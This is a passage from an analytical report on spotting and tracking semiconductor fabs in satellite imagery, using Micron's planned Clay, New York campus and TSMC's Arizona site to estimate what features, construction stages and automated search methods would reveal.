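The roofs of these stores should have many exhaust stacks. Trinity Consultants list 136 process and ventilation stacks on the hazardous materials buildings for Fabs 1 and 2, with separate outlets for acid, ammonia, solvent and flammable exhaust. If half of the eight buildings serve those two fabs, each has about 34 stacks. An ordinary warehouse doesn't need so many kinds of exhaust, although an analyst would see only the outlets, not what comes out.

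Engineers commonly limit explosion damage by fitting blast-relief panels or leaving a gap around the hazard. A blast-relief panel is a light section of wall or roof that gives way at low pressure and lets the blast escape before the building collapses. Wall panels are out of sight from above, and roof panels can look like ordinary cladding. Fire codes set the size of the gap according to the material and the quantity stored. An analyst can measure a gap easily, but the reason for it is harder to establish because sites also leave gaps for roads, drains and future extensions.

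The chemical store can be between fabs rather than at the back of the site, where Arizona State University would put it. Micron plans its stores between Fabs 1 and 2 and between Fabs 3 and 4.

Liquid chemicals usually arrive by tanker truck. A tanker bay, often under a canopy, has hose connections and a floor that drains spills into a sump. A parked tanker, about 2.5 metres wide and perhaps 15 metres long, may be easier to recognise than the bay. TSMC has a "Lorry Chemical Building" in Arizona, and the name suggests that tankers unload there, perhaps out of view. The receiving tanks can also be indoors, where the owner can control leaks and temperature.

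Silos are more likely to be visible. Trinity Consultants give map coordinates for two lime silos at Clay, about 807 metres apart. Water treatment plants often use lime to remove fluoride, which fabs produce in large amounts. Many other industries have lime silos, so these would support an identification only in combination with other features.

### Water treatment

A fab makes ultrapure water by passing ordinary water through filters, membranes and resins that remove dissolved salts. Most of this equipment fits indoors, so satellite images show little besides the building and perhaps some tanks.

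Wastewater equipment is more varied because different chemicals need different treatment. TSMC's Arizona plant has separate systems for acid, ammonia, fluoride and a developer used in lithography. It also recovers sulphuric acid and thickens sludge. A fab can operate for years without part of its eventual water plant. TSMC expected volume production in its first Arizona fab in early 2025, but its permit doesn't require a further plant, which would add biological treatment and equipment that concentrates brine, until June 2028.

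Open basins and round settling tanks make a wastewater plant easy to recognise, but an enclosed plant can be harder to identify. Clay would have water and wastewater buildings at four locations, each covering about 57,100 square metres, half the footprint of a fab. Their exhaust stacks would reach 43.9 metres above the ground, three metres lower than the fab's acid stacks. If the stacks are on the roof and as short as those on the fab, the water buildings will be nearly as tall as the fabs, and an analyst might count them as extra production buildings.

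Solar panels may help distinguish the fabs from the buildings around them. Micron intends to put panels on the water treatment buildings, the biological treatment buildings and the parking garages. It does not list the fabs, whose roofs will be full of exhaust equipment.

Some water equipment will be outside the campus. Onondaga County plans to build an industrial wastewater plant for Micron on 36 acres of an existing sewage treatment site. An analyst who looked only inside the fab's fence would miss the plant, and in imagery it would look like an expansion of the local sewage works.

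### Cooling, electricity and connections

The central utility building contains chillers, boilers, compressors and electrical equipment. Each fab at Clay would have its own, with a footprint of about 41,000 square metres and a height of 22.3 metres (73 feet). The cooling towers would release air 30.75 metres above the ground, so they would probably stand on the roof. Cooling towers are hard to hide because they shed heat by evaporating water and need open air.

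Cooling-tower outlets should form the most regular pattern on the campus. Trinity Consultants modelled 105 of them for each fab's utility building, each representing two units. The modelled outlets are 5.84 metres wide, or about 12 pixels at half a metre per pixel. If that width describes a single circle with the combined area of two openings, each opening spans about eight pixels. In either case, the analyst should see long rows of large circles. Many data centres have similar rows, so the pattern indicates a large cooling plant but not necessarily a fab.

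Each fab on the Micron campus would have an electrical yard and substation of about 16,300 square metres on its north side. Substations are usually easy to identify in sharp images because their transformers, switches and metal frames stand in orderly rows. Power lines are a less dependable sign. The local utility plans to connect its own substation to the campus through underground ducts, so an analyst may see no overhead line.

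Emergency generators at Clay would be much less conspicuous than one might expect from their number. The first two fabs would have 118 engines, 96 of them in the utility buildings. Each of those 96 would have an exhaust pipe about half a metre wide, which is less than two pixels in imagery with 0.3-metre resolution. The engines would run only during power failures, tests and maintenance, so smoke would be rare. In Arizona, the electricity company will provide backup power for TSMC's second fab from a shared set of diesel generators, so the fab will not need its own.

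Pipe bridges are steel frames that carry pipes and cables over roads and between buildings. They can show that a gas yard, a chemical store and a large closed building work together, which is stronger evidence than their being close together. But builders can put the same pipes in trenches or tunnels, and even a clear image of a bridge doesn't show what its pipes carry.

### What each feature looks like from above

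The ground sample distances below are estimated from object size and have not been tested on images. They assume that an object must be about two pixels across to be noticed and about ten to be identified. A dark tank on pale concrete may need fewer pixels, and an object in haze or clutter can need more. The dimensions come from the Clay plans where available and otherwise from common equipment sizes. The examples of where equipment is located come from Clay and TSMC's Arizona site, and two campuses are too few to show how often fabs in general put something indoors or off site.

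| Feature and purpose | Shape and size from above | To see it | To name it | Indoors or off site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers and stacks: clean and release exhaust | Rows of outlets 0.7–1.3 m wide; scrubbers a few metres across | 0.3–0.5 m | Rows at 0.3 m; a single stack needs about 0.1 m | Scrubbers can be indoors or enclosed; stacks still need an outlet |
| Thermal oxidisers: burn solvent vapour | Boxes a few metres across; hot outlets 0.15–0.25 m wide | 2 m | 0.3 m, with visible ducts | Can be inside the fab, leaving only narrow outlets |
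| Gas yard: supplies bulk gases | About 42,300 m² of tanks, pipes and cooling equipment | 10 m | 0.5 m | Supplier may own it; pipeline can replace it |
| Air separation column: makes nitrogen, oxygen and argon | Small in outline, 52 m tall, with a long shadow | 3 m, from shadow | About 1 m, with a clear shadow | Absent if gas arrives by truck or pipeline |
| Hazardous materials building: stores dangerous supplies | Closed building of about 24,400 m² with many small stacks | 10 m | 0.3 m, and only in context | Small fab may use protected rooms |
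| Bulk chemical tanks and tanker bays: receive liquids | Tanks 3–4 m wide; trucks 2.5 by 15 m | 1–2 m | 0.3–0.4 m | Often possible under a roof; TSMC has a dedicated building |
| Water plant: purifies water and treats waste | About 57,100 m² at each main Clay location; halls, tanks or basins | 10 m | 1 m for open basins; enclosed plant needs context | Purification mostly indoors; some Clay treatment off site |
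| Central utility building: provides cooling, heat and compressed air | About 41,000 m², with rows of openings 4–6 m wide | 10 m for building; 2 m for openings | 0.5 m | Chillers and boilers indoors; cooling towers outside |
| Substation: lowers grid voltage | About 16,300 m² of equipment in rows | 10 m | 0.5–1 m | Switchgear can be indoors; some equipment at utility's site |
| Emergency generators: supply backup power | Outdoor units about 3 by 12 m; indoor units show exhaust pipes 0.5 m wide | 1.5 m outdoors; 0.25 m for pipes | 0.3 m outdoors | Mostly indoors at Clay; shared plant for TSMC's second fab |
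| Pipe bridges: connect buildings | Narrow strips 3–6 m wide | 2 m | 0.5 m | Trenches or tunnels can replace them |

Most of the large sites are visible at 10-metre resolution, but the details that show what they are for are visible only at half a metre or finer. The chemical store would be easy to find in free Sentinel-2 images but might be hard to identify even in the sharpest commercial ones.

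### Labelling the campus at Clay

Under the plan for Clay, a sharp image taken after the first two fabs are complete should show car parks at the southern edge, near New York State Route 31, with office and chip-testing buildings to their north. Next come the fabs, built from west to east and joined to each other. Hazardous materials buildings stand between Fabs 1 and 2. North of the fabs are the electrical yards and the gas yards with their tall columns.

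The permit and planning documents confirm the purpose of all these areas, as well as that of the utility buildings, water plants and biological treatment buildings. Trinity Consultants links most of them to particular outlets, such as exhaust stacks for the fabs and chemical stores, and cooling towers for the utility buildings and gas yards. The two sets of documents agree, but both rely on Micron's design, so they aren't independent checks.

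Individual stacks are harder to identify in imagery. An appendix to the air model gives the location of each source, so an analyst could use it to label a dot on the fab's roof as acid or solvent exhaust. At an undeclared fab, the analyst would have no such list and should label the dot only as a stack.

Other labels would be inferences even at Clay. The outlet heights suggest that the cooling towers are on the utility buildings' roofs. Pipe bridges and tanker bays are plausible, but neither appears in the CHIPS Program Office's list of main components. A canopy beside a chemical store might be a tanker bay. A tanker parked underneath would make that more likely but wouldn't identify the chemical.

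The plan also shows that Clay would have 15 stormwater areas covering about 269,000 square metres in total, more than the four gas yards combined. Eight of these would be permanently wet ponds that hold and clean rain from roofs and roads. An analyst without the plan might mistake them for industrial wastewater ponds.

Labels for the eastern half of the campus are less certain. CHIPS for America's *Appendix H Historic and Cultural Resources*, a file that also contains the air-quality appendix, explains that the four-fab model duplicates the emission sources of Fabs 1 and 2 to represent Fabs 3 and 4. The stack sizes for Fabs 3 and 4 are therefore assumptions, and Micron could change them before construction.

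The building areas come from a June 2025 draft and may change too. NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* records that a final statement followed and that the CHIPS Program Office approved the project's funding on 16 December 2025. Analysts can compare labels with real buildings earlier at TSMC's Arizona campus, where the first fab, water centre, utility plant, electrical building and a chemical building had approval for partial occupancy by May 2024.

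## Following construction from cleared ground to working factory

A fab typically takes two to four years to build, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For part of that time the building has no roof, so an analyst can see structures that will later be hidden. Some are visible for only a few weeks.

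### The order of work

Fab construction starts with clearing the ground. According to the CHIPS Program Office's draft of June 2025, Micron's crews at Clay would disturb about 4 square kilometres of ground and clear trees from 1.8 square kilometres of it. They would begin in the west, where the first fab will stand, then lay haul roads, level the ground and set up yards for storing materials and casting concrete parts. Free 10-metre images show the clearing, but a warehouse or a housing estate can start the same way. Micron also planned a rail spur and a conveyor to bring in fill, which would at least suggest an unusually big project.

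Excavation and piling come next. Sharp images can show drilling rigs and rows of pier heads, and analysts can first measure the building's outline from the edges of the pit. At Clay, crews would also lay underground utility lines at this stage. Open trenches between the future fab, gas yard and chemical stores can reveal connections that will later be buried.

The subfab columns are usually the first clear difference from a warehouse. They are heavy and close together, and they carry a second floor. A warehouse normally has a slab on the ground and slender columns set far apart to leave room for racks and forklifts. At the column spacing in Brownjohn's design example, a building the size of Micron's Boise fab would have roughly 1,500 subfab columns. Each metre-wide column would span about three pixels at a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, but would fill only a ninth of a pixel at 3 metres.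 The pattern makes an ordinary warehouse unlikely, but other heavy buildings with several floors can look much the same.

The waffle slab is a more specific sign of a fab, because few buildings need a floor that is very stiff and also lets air through. If its ribs are a metre apart, the pixels have to be half a metre or smaller to show the grid, since each rib and each gap needs at least one pixel. In coarser images the slab looks like any other concrete floor. A builder could also hide the grid by putting up the frame and roof before finishing the floor. Micron plans to use precast concrete at Clay, so pieces of ribbed floor might lie in the casting yard before cranes lift them into place, which would give the analyst another chance to see the pattern.

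Trusses then go up over the cleanroom, but sports halls and aircraft hangars can look similar at that point. Once the roof covers the trusses, the outside of the building changes little, although much of the work remains.

Utility work starts long before the roof is finished, and some of it is far from the fab. Under the June 2025 plan, the local electricity company would expand its substation between late 2025 and late 2027, and the water authority would lay a new main about 35 kilometres long. An analyst who follows such trenches to a cleared site can infer, perhaps before any columns are standing, that the future occupant needs far more power and water than a warehouse does.

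The machines that process wafers arrive when the cleanroom is ready. VerWey quotes ASML saying that one of its extreme ultraviolet lithography systems fills 40 freight containers and travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. From above, the trucks look like any others. They would also arrive at a busy site, since the CHIPS Program Office expected about 4,200 construction workers a day at Clay during a six-month peak for each fab. If each worker drove alone and each car took up 25 square metres, the parked cars would cover 105,000 square metres, nearly the footprint of the fab. Fully equipping a fab usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware, though Micron thought it could partly equip its first New York fab in three quarters.

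When production starts, staff cars replace the builders' cars. Each fab at Clay would have at least 2,000 manufacturing employees, working in shifts around the clock. Vapour above the cooling towers and a partly full car park early on a Sunday are reasonable signs that a plant is running. The change in cars may be hard to see on a campus where the builders move straight on to the next fab.

The CHIPS Program Office expected the foundations, shell and other exterior work to take about a year per fab. The table's breakdown of that year is a rough estimate, and the pixel sizes are also estimates.

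| Stage | Time in view | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and levelling | About 6 months at Clay | 10 m |
| Excavation and piling | 3–4 months (estimate) | 10 m for the pit, 0.5 m for rigs |
| Subfab columns | 2–3 months (estimate) | 0.3–0.5 m |
| Waffle slab | 2 months (estimate) | 0.5 m or finer |
| Trusses | 1–2 months (estimate) | 1 m |
| Finished roof | Life of the building | 10 m |
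| Utility plant under construction | Up to 2 years | 0.5–2 m |
| Tool delivery | 9–24 months | 0.5 m, for trucks |
| Operation | Years | 0.5 m, for cars and vapour |

### How long the whole job takes

VerWey compared dates for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days, or a little under two years, after construction began.

| Place | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
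|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | – |

Construction times for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Chinese fabs averaged 747 days in the 2000s and were built faster after that. Even China's 32 fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 days on average. But VerWey notes that foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in China, and a state building a fab in secret might not have their experience.

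Recent American projects have taken longer still. *Semiconductors*, a page by the engineering firm Jacobs, says that Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, which Jacobs designed, was "delivered" in three and a half years, nearly twice VerWey's world average. Jacobs is advertising its speed, however, and "delivered" may mean a finished building rather than working production. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and expected volume production from its first fab there in early 2025, three to four years later. Micron broke ground at Boise in September 2022 and was still working on the main structure in the summer of 2026.

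None of these projects shows that fab construction in Asia has slowed. VerWey's Chinese and Taiwanese averages are a better guide to a fast build, although individual fabs may have been built much faster. The averages leave out permitting and preparation before construction, so an analyst who spots the first clearing may have more time than the table suggests. They also leave out extensions to existing fabs, so an analyst watching an existing campus may have less time.

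If three passes in ten were clear, Sentinel-2 would collect about 40 usable images even in 675 days, so an analyst watching the right place would almost certainly see the building go up.

### How Micron's dates moved at Clay

Published schedules can help an analyst decide when to look, but they change. Onondaga County's development agency approved the final impact statement for Clay on 7 November 2025, five months after the draft. Construction Dive and CNYBJ, a business newspaper in central New York, reported the new schedule.

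| Milestone | Draft, June 2025 | Final, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 construction starts | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
| Fab 1 construction ends | Q2 2028 | Q3 2030 |
| Fab 2 construction starts | Q3 2028 | Q4 2030 |
| Fab 2 construction ends | Q4 2030 | Q4 2033 |
| Fab 3 construction starts | Q3 2033 | Q3 2035 |
| Fab 4 construction starts | Q2 2039 | Q3 2039 |

The start of construction on the first fab slipped by two quarters and its completion by nine, so the planned construction time grew from about two and a half years to more than four. Micron said it had updated its dates based on how long other new American fabs had taken. The draft had scheduled the building to be finished in 2028 and operations to start in the first quarter of 2029, although Construction Dive described the change as moving the opening from 2028 to 2030.

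It is less clear how firm the new dates are. Cleanroom Technology's *Construction delayed for $100bn semiconductor fabrication plant in New York* quotes the statement's description of the schedule as "potential revised". Construction Briefing links the schedule to an amended funding agreement, which made a two-year change to when Micron could choose to start the first two fabs. In the local public radio report *Micron environmental report gets final approval* (WRVO, 2025), county executive Ryan McMahon called the dates a possible worst case and said the first fab would be complete in 2029.

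McMahon also explained that "construction" in the statement meant pouring concrete. Tree removal was due to begin in December 2025 because crews had to finish it before the endangered Indiana bat returned in April. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude from the cleared ground that the project was months ahead of schedule.

Mass excavation was under way in May, according to *Micron NY Update*, a company presentation (Nehme, 2026). Micron poured the first concrete on 9 July, according to *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, a Korean news report (박, 2026). *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026) reports that the company described this as more than a quarter ahead of the original schedule. But if McMahon's definition is right, the pour came nine days after the end of the quarter given in the final statement. Micron was presumably measuring against a different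 schedule or milestone.

By late 2026, four months of concrete work would leave foundations and perhaps some lower columns, but probably not a closed shell. Nehme's timeline and *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026), a local news report from 1 December, put the first wafers in 2030, while 박 gives 2029 for the first memory chips.

### The chance of a clear look at the slab

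The waffle slab is much easier to miss than the building. Let p be the probability that one look at the site is free of cloud. If the looks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one clear image is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table takes p as 0.3 and assumes that the slab stays uncovered for 60 days.

| Looks in 60 days | Average interval | Chance of at least one clear image |
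|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 30% |
| 2 | 30 days | 51% |
| 4 | 15 days | 76% |
| 7 | about 9 days | 92% |
| 12 | 5 days | 98.6% |

Sentinel-2's five-day interval gives 12 looks and a 98.6 per cent chance, but its 10-metre pixels are too coarse to show the grid of ribs, which requires sub-metre images. If a commercial satellite photographs the site once a month, the chance is 51 per cent. Raising it above 90 per cent takes seven sub-metre images, and someone has to order most of them before knowing what the building is.

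新浪网's *吉林一号全球任意地点每天重访几十次* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Jilin-1, a Chinese constellation of commercial imaging satellites, can revisit any place dozens of times a day and cover the world's land six times a year. Routine coverage at that rate would capture the slab about once in the 60 days, with a 30 per cent chance of a clear image. A site that the operator already suspects could be imaged hundreds of times in the same period.

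Those hundreds of looks would not be independent, though. Two dozen passes on one overcast day all record the same cloud. Bad weather can also last for weeks, and the formula then overestimates the chance of a clear image. Suppose half of all 60-day periods fall in a wet season, when 5 per cent of looks are clear, and half in a dry season, when 55 per cent are. The average is still 30 per cent. With 12 looks, the chance of at least one clear image is 46 per cent in the wet season and almost 100 per cent in the dry season, or 73 per cent overall instead of 98.6. With two looks, it is 10 per cent and 80 per cent, or 45 per cent overall instead of 51.

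Persistent cloud therefore harms the strategy of taking many pictures the most. It also gives a builder who wants to hide something a reason to pour the floor in the wet season.

The 60-day figure is an assumption. With monthly images, a slab covered after 30 days would be photographed once, while one left open for 120 days would be photographed four times, with a 76 per cent chance of at least one clear image. Crews on a very large fab are also likely to build the floor in sections. Each section may be visible only briefly, but some part of the grid could stay in view for much longer than 60 days. In either case, the lack of a clear image of a slab in an archive is poor evidence that the building never had one.

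### Comparing images with announcements

Two recent studies used satellite images to check companies' statements about their building sites. The first concerns a data centre, but its method would work for a fab. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, follows a facility in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder, Khazna, planned 20 data halls on a 100,000-square-metre site. The study uses six sharp images from Google Earth and two Sentinel-2 images at 10-metre resolution, taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

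Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and the images support this. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it. FAS used a sharper image from a month later to identify the line as the start of a paved road.

The next announcement fits the images less well. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground in the east. Work could have continued in the 18 days before the announcement, but an image from 22 August shows the steel frame only nearing completion and part of the eastern foundation still exposed. FAS concludes that the announcement was inaccurate, but allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

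Khazna had also promised to have the data centre operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April it gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase", which FAS considers much more realistic. By 13 November 2025, after the original deadline, the images showed significant progress on the roof.

The same set of images would have been much less reliable for catching a waffle slab. It has a 138-day gap between sharp images from November 2024 to April 2025, and a 73-day gap that summer. A slab left uncovered for 60 days could have been missed entirely in either gap. FAS also started from a known site. It considers optical imagery better suited to tracking construction than to finding data centres from scratch or following their operation.

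The second study looked at fabs directly. It is a brokerage note based on Jilin-1 satellite images of Micron and TSMC sites, summarized in *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026), dated 18 August, on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. According to the note, work on the main structure was advancing steadily at Micron's Idaho fab, and the New York project had reached the same stage after its first concrete pour. Construction areas were also growing at Micron's sites in Singapore and Japan. The note described this progress as broadly consistent with Micron's own statements. It also reported that some buildings at TSMC's Arizona campus were reaching their full height while groundwork continued elsewhere.

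These are plausible things to see from space, but the summary gives no image dates, pixel sizes or measurements, so a reader can't repeat the comparison. It also doesn't name the broker or the analysts. Some of the findings go beyond what an image can establish. For example, an image can show concrete at Clay but not that it was the first pour, which the analysts could have learned from Micron's announcement the month before.

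The note also had a commercial purpose. It argues that overseas fabs are moving from structural work to cleanrooms and utility systems, and names three Chinese engineering companies that could benefit. Investors may find it useful to know that a declared fab is roughly on schedule. The note is less useful to an analyst looking for an undeclared fab, because the sites it covers were already known to be fabs.

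## Searching a whole country automatically

The analysts who checked Khazna's, Micron's and TSMC's statements already knew where to look. To find an undeclared fab, a program would have to search images of an entire country, pick out the new buildings that might be fabs, and produce a list short enough for people to check. Researchers have built and tested most of the parts of such a search, but they haven't tested them on fabs.

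### From coarse images to a short list

The search starts with coarse images because sharp ones contain far more data. A country of one million square kilometres fills 10 billion pixels at a ground sample distance of 10 metres and 4 trillion at half a metre. A program compares coarse images from different dates and marks the places that have changed. Filters remove changes of the wrong size or shape. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, scores the rest. The operator then obtains sharp images of the highest-scoring sites for human analysts to examine.

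IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded a search of this kind, for heavy construction of any sort, in its SMART programme. Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview* explains that five teams competed to search areas of around 1,000 square kilometres using eight years of images.

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes the software company Kitware's entry. Its first stage works at 10-metre resolution. For each type of satellite, the program merges a year's images into one by taking the median, which suppresses clouds and passing shadows. A neural network then scores every pixel for signs of construction. The program outlines areas that score above a threshold and discards any smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. The second stage examines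 the remaining sites at 2-metre resolution and rejects those that show neither site preparation nor active building.

Fabs on the scale of Micron's would pass these size filters. The building planned at Boise has about 15 times the minimum area, and the ground that crews would disturb at Clay is half the maximum. Yearly images are a bigger problem because they delay detection. A one-year delay would take up more than half of VerWey's 675-day average for recent Chinese fabs. GeoWATCH also doesn't identify what a building is for, and it might miss a fab built inside an existing warehouse because little would change outside.

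The people running SMART expected analysts to stay involved. Its manager, Jack Cooper, told IARPA that automated search of huge areas "won't ever be perfect", but he hoped it would free analysts to study high-priority cases in more depth.

### Satellites for each stage

The table gives typical figures for the main optical satellites. The revisit times ignore cloud, and several are the operators' own claims.

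| Satellites | Ground sample distance | Revisit time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 (United States) | 30 m; 15 m in black and white | 8 days | Free |
| Sentinel-2 (European Union) | 10 m | About 5 days | Free |
| PlanetScope (Planet) | 3–4 m | About daily | Commercial licence |
| WorldView (Vantor, formerly Maxar) | 0.3–0.5 m | About daily at chosen places | Commercial licence; new images to order |
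| Pléiades Neo (Airbus) | 0.3 m | About daily at chosen places | Commercial licence; new images to order |
| BlackSky | 0.35–1 m | Up to 15 times a day at chosen places | Commercial licence; new images to order |
| Jilin-1 (China) | 0.5–1 m | Dozens of times a day at chosen places; all land six times a year | Commercial; Chinese operator |

BlackSky's revisit figure of fifteen images a day comes from *Smartflow* (2025), which describes software for processing satellite images on a large scale. Imaging one place that often is useful for watching a suspect site, but it isn't the same as searching a country.

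Sentinel-2 photographs a strip 290 kilometres wide, while WorldView-3's strip is 13.1 kilometres wide, according to *A review of machine learning in processing remote sensing data* (2021). To cover a million square kilometres once without overlap, Sentinel-2 needs a strip about 3,400 kilometres long, and WorldView-3 needs one about 76,000 kilometres long. Jilin-1 and other large constellations reduce this difference by dividing the area among many satellites.

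Even researchers working with an official dataset can have trouble getting the images. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) used SMART's published labels of construction sites, but 62,556 of the 119,453 dated observations had no source image. WorldView and Planet images generally required separate licences, so the researchers relied on Sentinel-2, for which they recovered 88 per cent of the listed observations. An international inspectorate would have a larger budget, but companies and governments could still refuse to supply it with images.

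### How a program finds change

The simplest method subtracts one image from another. If a pixel had brightness x₁ on the first date and x₂ on the second, the program marks a change when

|x₂ − x₁| > t

where t is a threshold. Suppose a green field reflects 10 per cent of red light and new concrete reflects 30 per cent. A threshold of 10 percentage points catches the concrete. It also catches the same field after ploughing if the bare soil reflects 25 per cent.

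Newer methods compare learned features instead of brightness. A neural network converts each patch of an image into a list of numbers that captures its texture and shapes, and the program measures the distance between the lists from the two dates. Two ploughed fields of different colours can then count as similar, while a field and a roof count as different. *SpotDiff* (2026) combines such features with a second network that outlines objects matching a written prompt, and "roof" was the best prompt for building changes.

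A third approach is to outline every building on both dates and subtract the first map from the second. This ignores fields, but it depends on the images lining up. If a building 472 metres long appears to move sideways by two 10-metre pixels, the subtraction leaves a false strip of new building covering 9,440 square metres, enough to pass GeoWATCH's size filter.

Tall buildings can trigger false alarms even when the images are correctly aligned. A 49-metre building's shadow is about 57 metres shorter when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon than when it is at 30, so a strip of ground up to that width changes from dark to light between a winter and a summer image. Buildings also appear to lean in images taken at an angle. At 20 degrees from vertical, the roof of the same building appears about 18 metres from its true position, or 36 pixels in a half-metre image.

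Better models reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Some recent methods compared in *Large-Small Model Collaboration for Farmland Semantic Change Detection* (2026) still produced false alarms where shadows or lighting had changed strongly.

Many alarms detect real changes, but of the wrong kind. SMART's labels exclude solar fields, golf courses, sports fields, separate car parks, disaster damage, and demolition without rebuilding. A search for fabs would need to exclude these and most heavy construction.

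### What the building-change tests measure

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of real cases that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a method scores well only if both are high.

| Test set | What it covers | Example F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| WHU-CD | 20.5 km² of aerial images | 95.5% |
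| LEVIR-CD | 637 image pairs from Texas at 0.5 m | 92.1% |
| LEVIR-CD+ | 985 pairs with more varied changes | 85.3% |
| SpaceNet 7 | Monthly images of 101 places at 4 m | 45% |

The first two scores come from *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026). *Beyond Quadratic* (2026) gives the third, for a 2025 model called ConvFormer-CD. *Tracking the industrial growth of modern China with high-resolution panchromatic imagery* (Brewer, Lv and Runfola, 2023) reports the last, which was among the top results in SpaceNet 7, a 2021 competition. Contestants had to follow buildings through time, so this score isn't directly comparable with the others, but it shows how much harder the work becomes when buildings fill only a few pixels. That would matter less for a fab than for a house.

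High scores on LEVIR-CD are weak evidence that a method would work in a search for fabs. According to *Revisiting the Efficient Architectures for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026), the dataset contains apartments, houses, warehouses and small garages. Each image covers a square 512 metres on a side, and a building the size of Micron's Boise fab would fill 43 per cent of it. Some methods cut the images into smaller pieces. *Training-Free Building Change Detection with Example-Induced Discriminants* (2026) uses pieces 256 pixels, or 128 metres, wide on LEVIR-CD. A piece that size could fall entirely within a fab's roof, with no visible edge to show that the roof belonged to a building.

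The scores also count pixels rather than buildings, and the test areas are small. LEVIR-CD's 128 test pairs cover about 34 square kilometres, all chosen to study building change. Most of a country has no construction under way, and any field or hillside there could trigger a false alarm.

### Recognising the type of factory

Once the program has found a new building, it must classify it. Even outlining the structures on an industrial site can be hard. Brewer and colleagues trained a network on images of Shanghai, found that it performed poorly on industrial structures, and trained it further on images of Chinese factories, power stations and ports. On 37 held-out images, only 30 per cent of the structures it detected overlapped a real one by at least a tenth of their combined area, and only 11 per cent did so by at least half. The network was of an older type, and newer ones would probably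 do much better.

Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested a method for identifying a facility's type without training on labelled images. They collected 800 satellite images, at half-metre resolution, of coal power stations, nuclear power stations, oil refineries, liquefied gas terminals, steelworks and sewage works in India, China and the United States. For each type, a language model described the expected parts, such as a coal yard or a thin chimney. A second model, which can read images, estimated the probability that each part was visible. The program made these estimates for the whole site and for close-ups of the places most likely to contain a small part, then averaged the results.

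The method reached an average F1 score of 80.2 per cent with Gemma 4, an open model, and 95.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could be adapted to fabs by writing descriptions of gas yards, cooling towers and rows of exhaust stacks. Mondal and colleagues adapted it similarly to recognise when brick kilns had switched to a cleaner design. Adding descriptions of the new design raised the score for this task from 0.34 to 0.73 at 100 kilns.

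But small parts contributed little to the main result. The program first shrank each image of a whole site, about two kilometres wide, to 224 pixels across, or roughly 9 metres per pixel. Gemma 4 scored 78.6 per cent using only these coarse images, and zooming in added 1.6 points. Refineries and sewage works evidently have layouts that remain recognisable at that scale. A fab's main building looks much more like other large factories, so a classifier for fabs would have to rely more on the small parts.

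The test also had only six possible answers, and every image belonged to one of them. If shown a fab, the program would have called it a power station or one of the other five. The results therefore don't show how often it would mistake a warehouse or a display factory for a fab.

*MONETA* (Yüksel, Thiem and colleagues, 2026) covers the broader task of sorting 1,000 European businesses into 20 sectors, including manufacturing. Given only a business's name, GPT-5 Mini chose the correct sector 62.0 per cent of the time. Adding a satellite image raised this to 66.8 per cent, while adding text from websites and reference works raised it to 71.9 per cent. In one example, a model took a waste company's large sheds as a sign of manufacturing. An undeclared fab would have no helpful website and might have a false name or none at all.

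Foundation models may reduce the need for labelled examples, because they learn general features from very large collections of images before a user adapts them to a particular task. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) applies this idea to mapping the world from sparse labels. Ramirez and colleagues describe two others, SkySense and OlmoEarth, which learn from sequences of satellite data. Such a model could help separate industrial land from farmland with few labelled examples, but it still couldn't detect exhaust stacks in 10-metre images.

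Ramirez and colleagues want a model that could take a series of images and produce text explaining that a completed building is probably a data centre. They have built training data for it but report no performance results. Their labels are also much less specific than that, because SMART's "industrial" category groups factories, power stations, warehouses and distribution centres together.

No model trained specifically to recognise fabs appears to be public. An intelligence agency or an investment firm may have one, but no one has published a recall or false-alarm rate for detecting fabs.

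### The search for missile sites in China

The closest published test of a whole search is *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, University of Missouri, 2017), which covered about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Three students each took between 40 and 80 hours to search the area by eye. A neural network trained on fewer than 100 missile sites elsewhere in China produced about 2,100 candidates. People reviewed these in 42 minutes on average, about 81 times faster than the search by eye.

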